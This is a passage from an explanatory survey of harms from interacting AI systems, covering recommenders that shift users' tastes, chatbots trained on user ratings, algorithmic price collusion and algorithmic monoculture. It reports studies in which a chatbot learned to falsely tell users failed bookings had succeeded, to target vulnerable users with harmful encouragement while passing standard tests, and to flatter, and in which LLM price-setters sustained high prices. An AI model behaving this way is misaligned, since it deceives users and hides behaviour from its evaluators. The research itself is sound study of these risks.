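Even without a population, a common method called Q-learning failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, most of its cooperative moves followed another cooperative move, when rewards were high. It therefore overestimated the value of cooperating.

One remedy is to move the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's sacrifice benefits whichever learner comes next. This worked well in the game but not in a simulated news recommender. There, seeing a topic made readers more interested in it, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Krueger and colleagues built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the result doesn't show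 how easily real readers' interests change.

### Earlier and later tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who started with similar tastes and whose choices would become more predictable if their tastes moved in certain directions. A recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users towards one of these more predictable tastes, and one trained for short-term engagement did so to a lesser degree. The long-term recommender scored higher on engagement, 7.49 to 5.71. But judged by the users' original tastes, its recommendations scored −0.08, while those of the short-term recommender scored 1.99.

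It isn't obvious that the original tastes should decide. In the video example, the better plan depends on which of the user's tastes does the judging:

| Taste used to judge both weeks | Gardening both weeks | Gossip both weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste at the start | 12 | 8 |
| Her taste at the time | 12 | 13 |
| Her taste at the end | 12 | 18 |

A recommender has the strongest incentive to change a user's tastes when it is judged by her final tastes, because that standard ignores what she would have said at the start. Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is similar, since people rate an answer after it has influenced them.

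Her initial taste is no safer as a standard. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, a user already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences. A system that always serves those preferences will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will try to revive his interest if he loses it. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition will make him a poet and keep him one even though he hates it.

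Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. One of their own proposals allows only policies that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no system at all. In Bob's case, the only such policy is to do nothing. They also point out that we can't tell from the numbers alone whether a change is acceptable. If the gossip videos were chemistry lessons, many people would be glad that the user had come to like them.

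### Experiments on real feeds

An incentive to change people matters only if the system can change them. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders had on people's preferences in practice. Most large field experiments since then have measured political attitudes, which are only one of the things a feed might change.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation and knowledge did not change significantly. In a companion experiment, *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023),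 Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They detected no effect on any of eight measures of attitudes.

In an experiment on X, by contrast, Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that switching users from a chronological feed to the ranked one for seven weeks moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction (*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, 2026). Switching people who already used the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, perhaps because they kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed. If so, experiments that switch ranking off, like the one on Facebook and Instagram, may miss changes that ranking has already caused.

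These experiments are good evidence against large, quick effects of ranking on political attitudes. They are weaker evidence about effects on narrower tastes or effects that build up over years of use, and they didn't test a system trained to change attitudes. A platform can also have a lot of performative power over what people click on but little over how they vote.

### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

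A chatbot can argue with its users, reassure them or omit information. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot would learn if it were trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on ratings from other language models simulating users.

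In one test, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, some users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and the chatbot learned to give it. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded such answers, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, since they rarely include the kind of user who triggers the bad behaviour.

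Williams and colleagues also read the reasoning that the trained models wrote before answering. It usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user and often showed a willingness to manipulate. The researchers don't treat this as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Training can produce this behaviour without any intent on the model's part, because it reinforces whatever earns good ratings.

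These users were simulated, and the model is now old. A real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) in check.

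Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no release test specifically for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. OpenAI's account is good evidence that approval can reward flattery, but the company changed several things at once and didn't measure how much the ratings contributed. The episode also doesn't show that the model changed what its users wanted.

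### Measurements from 2026

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which users handed over value judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

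In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its value judgements, and these users often expressed regret. Users can't mark down a chatbot for a false belief they don't know they have, so a chatbot trained directly on these ratings could be rewarded for misleading them. The evidence is limited because users choose when to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

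Developers usually train a chatbot with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens if the reward model slightly favours agreement. In their idealised version of training,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained chatbot agrees with it 20 per cent of the time. If agreement scores one point more than correction, training with β = 1 raises that to 40 per cent, and β = 2 raises it to 65 per cent. If correction scores one point more, β = 1 lowers it to 8 per cent.

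To see which case is more common, the researchers took a set of prompts that contained a mistaken belief. For each prompt, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

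*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that the human choices behind such models favour agreement only weakly. In three datasets, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right. The two papers are compatible, since people may favour agreement only slightly on average but strongly on certain questions. When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. For the same kinds of claims in Community Alignment, a dataset that samples people from five countries, the less agreeable answer led by 2.3 points.

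### Remedies and their costs

A developer can shorten the horizon over which a system optimizes, but this makes the system less capable and may encourage clickbait. OpenAI planned to lengthen it after the GPT-4o update, writing in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that users come to regret, but it would reward flattery more if they come to like it.

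Another option is to penalise the system for changing users' tastes. In the 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues rewarded the recommender for content that would also suit users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The score by original tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21, but engagement fell by 30 per cent. When the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past data, as a real company would have to, engagement fell by 14 per cent. The penalty also discourages good changes, and random recommendations are only a rough guide to how people's tastes would develop on their own.

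For chatbots, Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example above, it is one point, which brings agreement back to 20 per cent. But the developer needs to detect reliably when the chatbot is agreeing with a user who is wrong, and the researchers haven't tested the penalty in training. Attempts to remove the bias from reward models have had mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models that had been right switched to a user's wrong answer. Its correction lowered this rate from 54.5 to 30.2 per cent for one model on one set of questions, but raised it from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent for another model on a different set.

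Filtering the training data can backfire too. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the booking data, the chatbot stopped claiming false bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

Developers can also base rewards on ratings from people other than the user. A chatbot usually knows nothing about an outside rater, so it can't learn to target that person's weaknesses, though it can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share. Shapira and colleagues suggest that when a question contains a mistake, the person who asked it may reward agreement more than an outside rater would, because the asker shares the mistake, but they haven't tested this. Outside raters may not know what the user needed, and they have to be paid, whereas users' ratings are free.

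Language models are cheaper judges, but they can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy. A small model trained with judges that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with judges told to play them down. Giving 14 existing models a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, about 7 points, without further training. A developer that removed users' ratings from training could therefore still end up with a more sycophantic chatbot if the chatbot had access to stored profiles of its users.

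## Pricing algorithms that respond to each other

A pricing algorithm learns from what customers buy, which also depends on what other sellers charge. If those sellers use algorithms too, each algorithm's prices become part of the data the others learn from. This can raise prices even when every seller had its own good reason for choosing its software.

Suppose two petrol stations on the same road pay €1.45 a litre for fuel and sell 2,000 litres a day between them. If both charge €1.60, each sells 1,000 litres and earns €150 a day. If one cuts its price to €1.55, it sells 1,800 litres and earns €180, while the other earns €30. If both charge €1.55, each earns €100. The station that cuts its price therefore earns €30 a day more than before until the other matches it, and then €50 a day less than before for as long as both prices stay low.

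If the managers check each other's prices once a week, a cut can earn an extra €210 before the rival responds, enough to make up for four days of low prices. It makes sense for one station to install software that matches any cut within ten minutes, because it then no longer loses a week's customers to a cheaper rival. The rival can now gain only about 20 cents from a cut, so it has no reason to make one. But the station with the software can still undercut its slow rival for a week at a time. Once both have the software, neither gains from cutting, and both can go on charging €1.60 without discussing it.

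Economists use the term tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. The competitive level here is the equilibrium price in a market that opens only once, so that nobody can retaliate. Prices above that level are called supracompetitive.

### A market with four sellers

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello built the market that most later studies use, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In each period, every seller sets a price, customers choose, and the sellers see one another's prices before the next period starts. Calvano and his co-authors had two sellers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses the same kind of demand with four. The share of customers who buy from seller i is

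q_i = e^((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (1 + the sum of e^((2 − p_j)/0.25) over all four sellers)

where p_i is the seller's price, 2 is the quality of its product, and 0.25 measures how different the four products are. The 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the seller's profit is (p_i − 1)q_i.

| Prices | Profit per seller |
|---|---|
| All four at 1.33 (competitive) | 0.08 |
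| All four at 2.05 (monopoly) | 0.20 |
| One at 1.50, three at 2.05 | 0.34 for the undercutter, 0.08 for each of the others |

A single owner of all four firms would charge 2.05. If the firms had separate owners, each would want the others to charge 2.05 but could raise its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by undercutting them.

The collusion index shows where a market lies between the two benchmarks:

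Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit, so an average profit of 0.14 gives about 0.5. The index can also be low when prices are high, because sellers that charge far more than 2.05 lose customers and earn little.

As in the trust game, the threat of retaliation works only if the discount factor δ is high enough. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) works out the condition for sellers that respond to any price cut by permanently charging the competitive price. In the four-seller market, a seller that undercuts the others gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later period, so undercutting is not profitable if δ is at least 0.14/(0.14 + 0.12) = 0.54. If the others notice a cut only one time in four, the minimum δ rises to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.03)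 = 0.82. Software that monitors rivals' prices all day makes cuts easier to notice, and software that changes prices every hour shortens the wait until retaliation, so both make high prices easier to sustain.

### How Q-learning reaches high prices

The algorithms in the 2020 study used Q-learning, the method that sometimes cooperated when it shouldn't have in Krueger and colleagues' game. A Q-learning seller starts with no knowledge of demand or of its rivals. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, p) for every situation s, meaning last period's prices, and every price p it could charge. The entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging p in that situation. With the settings that Keppo and colleagues use, the seller updates one entry after each period:

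new Q(s, p) = 0.85 × old Q(s, p) + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × the best entry for the new situation)

The seller usually charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes it tries one at random. These random trials become rarer over time.

Suppose four such sellers have reached a price of 2.05. Staying there is worth 0.20/(1 − 0.95) = 4.00 to each of them. One happens to try 1.50 and earns 0.34. If the others have learned to answer a cut with low prices, it then earns 0.08 for two periods before everyone returns to 2.05. In total the cut is worth

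0.34 + 0.95 × 0.08 + 0.95² × 0.08 + 0.95³ × 4.00 = 3.92

which is less than 4.00. If the table had valued the cut at 4.08, five trials would bring that entry down to 3.99, and the seller would then cut only in its random trials. The punishment has to last long enough, though. After only one period of low prices, the cut would be worth 4.03, and the seller would learn to make it.

How the sellers first reach 2.05 is harder to trace. When all four charge 1.33, one that tries 2.05 alone earns about 0.02 instead of 0.08, so a method that counted only current profit would learn to avoid price rises. Q-learning also counts 95 per cent of the value of the new situation, so it can rate a rise as worthwhile if the others sometimes follow. While all four are still trying many prices at random, they may happen to raise prices one after another, and later they repeat the sequences that were profitable.

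As Lee recounts, Calvano and his co-authors found that their algorithms reached prices above the competitive level, punished price cuts and then returned to the high price. But the learning was very slow. They counted it as complete only when the best price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need about 274 years to meet that condition alone.

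### Collusion or too little experimentation

Some economists doubt that these algorithms collude. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, 2023) and *Artificial Collusion* (Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel, 2022) showed that similar prices can result from too little exploration. In the four-seller example, the entry for cutting to 1.50 might be too low only because the seller tried that price a few times early on, when its rivals were pricing at random, and then stopped. In that case, the sellers charge 2.05 because none of them has learned that a cut would be profitable.

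John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that whether prices end up competitive can also depend on what an algorithm learns from each period. An algorithm can update only its estimate for the price it charged, or it can also work out what it would have earned at other prices.

Customers pay the same whichever explanation is right, but the remedies differ. High prices that result from ignorance should fall once one seller gets a better algorithm, but if they result from retaliation, a better algorithm may keep them high. The punishments in the 2020 study are evidence of retaliation, since sellers that had only failed to discover the benefit of cutting prices would have no reason to punish others. They don't show that retaliation causes every high price in such simulations.

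Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that cannot retaliate because they never observe their rivals' prices. Each seller fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, charges the price that looks most profitable, and adds a small random change in order to keep learning. In one of their examples with two sellers, demand for seller 1 is

2.5 − p₁ + 0.4p₂

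on average, and the same holds for seller 2 with the prices swapped. The competitive price is 1.56 and the price that maximises joint profit is 2.08.

If the two sellers' prices happen to rise and fall together, a seller that raises its price by 1 loses only 0.6 in sales, because its rival's increase adds back 0.4. The seller doesn't see the rival's price, so it underestimates how sensitive customers are to its own. It estimates its sales as 2.5 − 0.6p, where p is its own price, and the best price for that line is 2.08. Both sellers therefore charge the collusive price by mistake. If they vary their prices independently, each estimates the true slope of −1, and both end up charging 1.56.

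Wu and Zeevi prove that prices can settle at many different levels if sellers experiment less and less, but converge to the competitive level if sellers experiment enough and for long enough. They therefore call the high prices "failures to learn". In their model, a seller earns more if it includes rivals' prices in its demand estimates. But even sellers that do this only choose the best price for the next period, so the theory can't rule out collusion among sellers that plan further ahead, as Q-learning does.

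### Language models as price setters

A language model has already learned from a great deal of text about business, so it can set prices without centuries of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, latest version August 2026), using the two-seller market from the 2020 study, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

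Each seller was a copy of GPT-4 that set a price in each of 300 periods. Before each decision, it received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the preceding 100 periods, along with the plans and insights it had written one period earlier. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit. They didn't explain how demand worked, suggest cooperation or reveal that the rival was also a computer program, and the sellers could communicate only through their prices.

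The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, here called the profit prompt, they repeated that the seller should not do anything to undermine profitability. In the other, the volume prompt, they encouraged bolder experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the volume prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, and the average profit corresponded to a collusion index of about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

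Neither prompt would look suspicious to a regulator. GPT-4 agreed every time, under both prompts, that a lower price usually sells more, so the volume prompt didn't work by supplying missing information. Wording had a similar effect in auctions. Bidders reminded that lower bids cost less made a profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 per cent for those reminded that higher bids win more often.

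When a seller with the profit prompt competed with one with the volume prompt, both charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the volume prompt charged less and earned more than the other. Each seller could therefore have a reason to choose the more aggressive volume prompt, even though two sellers earn more when both use the profit prompt.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers looked at the plans the models had written. Sellers with the profit prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, the researchers returned completed runs to an early period, deleted the seller's notes and inserted a sentence that warned against price wars. Across 3,024 trials, the seller charged an average of 0.039 more than it originally had. Sentences that recommended undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered the price by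 0.038. Deleting the notes can't explain both results, since it would have moved prices in the same direction each time.

This is good evidence that the plans influence prices and that concern about price wars is one cause of high prices, though probably not the only one. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned price wars, and the average price under the volume prompt was more than 0.2 above the competitive level, several times the effect of an implanted sentence. Sellers also seem to have retaliated only mildly. After a rival cut its price by 10 cents, a seller with the profit prompt charged about 1 cent less in the next period, and one with the volume prompt charged about 0.2 cents less. These figures come from ordinary price movements, so they don't show how the sellers would have responded to a sudden large cut.

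In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with the profit prompt and GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, and average profit corresponded to an index of about 0.43. The outcome was less collusive than GPT-4's with the same prompt, but prices were still well above the competitive level.

### Sellers that use different models

Real competitors may buy their software from different companies. Lee tested this in the four-seller market with the cheapest models from four providers, namely Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a small DeepSeek model, all set to do as little reasoning as possible. Each combination played 20 runs of 200 periods. These are some of the results for the last 50 periods:

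| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

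On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. The particular combination of models seems to have mattered more. Gemini always opened at 3.00, and markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at higher prices. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop prices from settling in most runs. These effects of particular pairings are uncertain because they are not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. There is stronger evidence that a market with one of each model was less collusive than the average single-model market.

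When two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers competed, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and this small difference gave DeepSeek noticeably higher profits. After the first 30 periods, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude did so only 18 per cent of the time.

Such weak retaliation suggests that some of these high prices came from inertia. In four of the 20 runs with Gemini alone, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned about 0.03, less than half the competitive profit. Any one of them could have earned about 0.46 in a single period by cutting its price to 2.05. The models described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but they had failed to try a much more profitable price. The dispute about exploration therefore applies to language models as well as to Q-learning.

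Keppo and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about diversity. They used a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and varied the sellers' goals and information. A patient seller had a discount factor of 0.95, while a short-term seller had one of 0 and was supposed to care only about the current period. Two short-term sellers charged the competitive price. Each of the other combinations had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods:

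| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price with that many sellers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-term | 1.62 | 1.47 | 10% |
| Two patient, one of which can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 1.47 | 7% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

The paper compares every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, which makes the last three differences 36, 11 and 3 per cent. But the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Compared with the competitive price for the same number of sellers, three sellers reached the full monopoly price, four raised prices about as much as two did, and five still charged well above the competitive level, although their prices never settled. The figure for five sellers is the lowest price in the final period,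 so it may understate the difference. These results give less support than the paper suggests to the view that a few more competitors would solve the problem.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they varied different things. Keppo and colleagues weakened the conditions that tacit collusion depends on. A short-term seller has no reason to worry about retaliation, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't punish a cut. In Lee's markets, every seller had the same goal and the same information, and only the model differed. When Keppo and colleagues changed only the model, by pairing the 32-billion-parameter version with one of 14 billion, prices stayed 21 per cent above the competitive level. Both studies found that prices don't settle when one seller keeps changing its price. That seller was GPT in Lee's study and a Q-learning algorithm in Keppo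 and colleagues' study, where its presence kept prices within 8 per cent of the competitive level.

Diversity also helped less when Keppo and colleagues used GPT-5-mini. Two patient sellers charged 57 per cent more than the competitive price, and even with a short-term rival the difference was 36 per cent. Mild changes in the instructions may not be enough to make a seller short-sighted. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that profit is always better sooner than later, its average price hardly changed.

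Telling sellers not to collude worked in one setting but not in another. Two patient GPT-5-mini sellers given this instruction cut their prices to about 1.04, a level barely above cost that few firms would accept. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), where pairs of sellers chose quantities instead of prices, a written ban on collusion made no reliable difference, but a system that monitored the market and imposed penalties reduced severe collusion from 50 to 5.6 per cent of runs.

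### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations had become widely available by mid-2017. For *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) had detailed price records for every station in the country but no list of which ones used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed sharply within eight weeks of each other. About 30 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

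Stations that adopt may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. To allow for this, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, but its decision is unlikely to depend on conditions at any one station.

In this 2020 version of the paper, adoption raised the average margin over wholesale prices by 9 per cent, or 0.7 cents a litre. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change. This suggests that the software didn't raise margins just by predicting demand better or buying at better times, since that would have helped local monopolists too. In areas with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted, but rose by 28 per cent, or 2.2 cents a litre, if both did.

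In the published version of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) report the same pattern for areas with two or three stations, where margins rose only if all of them adopted pricing software. One would expect this if fast retaliation was the cause, because a station with software can still gain by undercutting a slow human rival and can't count on that rival to keep its price up. Not every theory predicts this result. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) that prices can rise for everyone, without collusion, when only one seller can change its prices faster than the others.

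In the 2020 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The researchers take this delay as a sign that the algorithms gradually learned to collude, since software that competed badly would have raised margins at once. That is plausible, but nobody examined the software, and station owners could also have spent the year learning how their rivals' software behaved and adjusting their own settings. At least one supplier offered its product to several brands, so the stations may not have been learning independently. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the estimates were about five times as large when the researchers used local broadband quality instead of brand decisions to account for differences between adopters and other stations.

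### RealPage and the rental market

Sellers who all take advice from the same vendor can keep prices high without algorithms that learn to retaliate. In the four-seller market, a vendor that advised every seller and wanted to maximise their combined profit could recommend a price of 2.05. Each seller would still be tempted to charge 1.50 instead, but the vendor could make that less likely by discouraging price cuts or by showing each seller that the others were following its recommendations.

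RealPage is a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that tenants filed a series of class actions in late 2022 and early 2023 against the company and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. The tenants alleged that RealPage had enabled landlords to collude to raise rents. Their central claim was that landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases, and that the software used this pooled information to advise competing landlords. RealPage has denied wrongdoing.

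A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to a filing of 15 October 2026. The court found the settlements fair and adequate for the tenants, but it did not decide whether RealPage or the landlords had broken the law. The payments also don't measure how much the software raised rents.

The US Justice Department brought its own case against RealPage in 2024 and announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. The settlement would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and any private data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned the prices of competing landlords, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

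Keppo and colleagues say their experiment supports restrictions on sharing private data, because prices fell from 1.80 to 1.58 when one of two sellers could no longer see its rival's past prices. The support is indirect, because the sellers had no common adviser and the hidden information was a rival's ordinary prices, which are public in many markets. A ban on sharing private data would not stop petrol stations, for example, from reading each other's signs.

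### The need for an agreement

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors before it treats high prices as collusion. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids a "contract, combination or conspiracy" that restrains trade. A firm that watches its rivals and independently decides not to undercut them has usually done nothing illegal. When landlords use a common vendor, prosecutors can look for contracts, shared data, and messages that show what each landlord knew about the others. Two firms whose algorithms have separately learned to avoid price cuts may have left no such evidence, and they may not know what their algorithms have learned.

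Merchants can't reliably find out whether a pricing algorithm will collude by asking it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not, although sellers based on GPT-4 had kept prices high in their experiments. A merchant could accept this assurance in good faith and still charge prices above the competitive level. American officials have warned firms against relying on such ignorance. Fish and colleagues report that Daniel Glad of the Justice Department told a conference in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

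Some new state laws make it easier to bring cases over shared pricing software. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing algorithms that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. Plaintiffs under the state's antitrust law no longer have to allege facts in their complaint that tend to rule out independent action by the sellers. New York's law, in force since December 2025, forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on recommendations from software that uses information it collects from several landlords.

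These laws fit the allegations against RealPage much better than the laboratory experiments. If two shops each train their own algorithm on public prices, they share no vendor and have made no agreement, so California's ban would not apply to them even if they ended up charging the monopoly price. Legislators could try to regulate the algorithms directly, but the studies of language models show that such a rule would be hard to write. A ban on instructions to collude would not have covered either of Fish and colleagues' prompts. A rule that held the firm with the highest price responsible would have penalised Gemini in its market with DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek earned more by charging slightly less.

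## When many decision-makers rely on the same model

Pricing algorithms can raise prices by responding to each other, but decision-makers can also cause harm together without responding to each other. If ten employers buy the same screening model, it makes the same mistakes at all ten, even if none of them knows what software the others use. When many decision-makers use the same or very similar models, researchers call it monoculture. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field has the same crop.

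Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant with probability 0.2, and she applies to all of them. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model, the chance is one in five. When 1,000 qualified people apply to all ten employers, there are 2,000 wrongful rejections on average in both cases. With independent errors, each person gets about two rejections on average, while with a shared model, about 200 people are rejected by all ten employers and the rest by none.

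Real employers fall in between, and a modest overlap in their errors makes a large difference. Suppose a quarter of qualified applicants are hard to judge, perhaps because they have unusual careers. Each employer wrongly rejects 70 per cent of them, but only one in 30 of the others. The overall error rate is still 20 per cent and the employers still decide separately, but all ten now reject about one qualified applicant in 140.

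### A better algorithm and worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a model can harm the employers too. They analysed two firms that each hire one person, in random order. A candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither can observe that worth directly. Each firm ranks the candidates, using either its own judgement or a shared algorithm, and hires the highest-ranked person still available. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's judgement, but it gives both firms the same ranking, with the same errors.

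Suppose there are three candidates, worth £20,000, £10,000 and nothing. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.5 for a firm's own judgement and 0.46 for the algorithm, the firm puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. A firm's average gain is then:

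| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | £12,415 | £12,288 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | £12,766 | £12,358 |

A firm earns more with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then ends up with £57 less than if both had relied on their own judgement.

The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms use the algorithm, the second one to hire takes the algorithm's second choice. The best candidate is therefore not hired whenever the algorithm ranks her last, which happens 12.7 per cent of the time. When the firms judge separately, she is not hired only if both pass over her, which happens 11.6 per cent of the time, even though each firm is less accurate than the algorithm.

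Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either one must be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. When both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though they would do better in total if neither did. The Mallows model of rankings always meets both conditions. Plackett–Luce, another standard model, never meets the first, and in that model sharing a ranking makes no difference.

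For the loss to arise, the algorithm must also be only slightly better than the firms. In the example, it must put the best candidate first between about 59.3 and 60.5 per cent of the time. Both firms gain from sharing a more accurate algorithm, while a firm whose rival uses a less accurate one does better by not using it.

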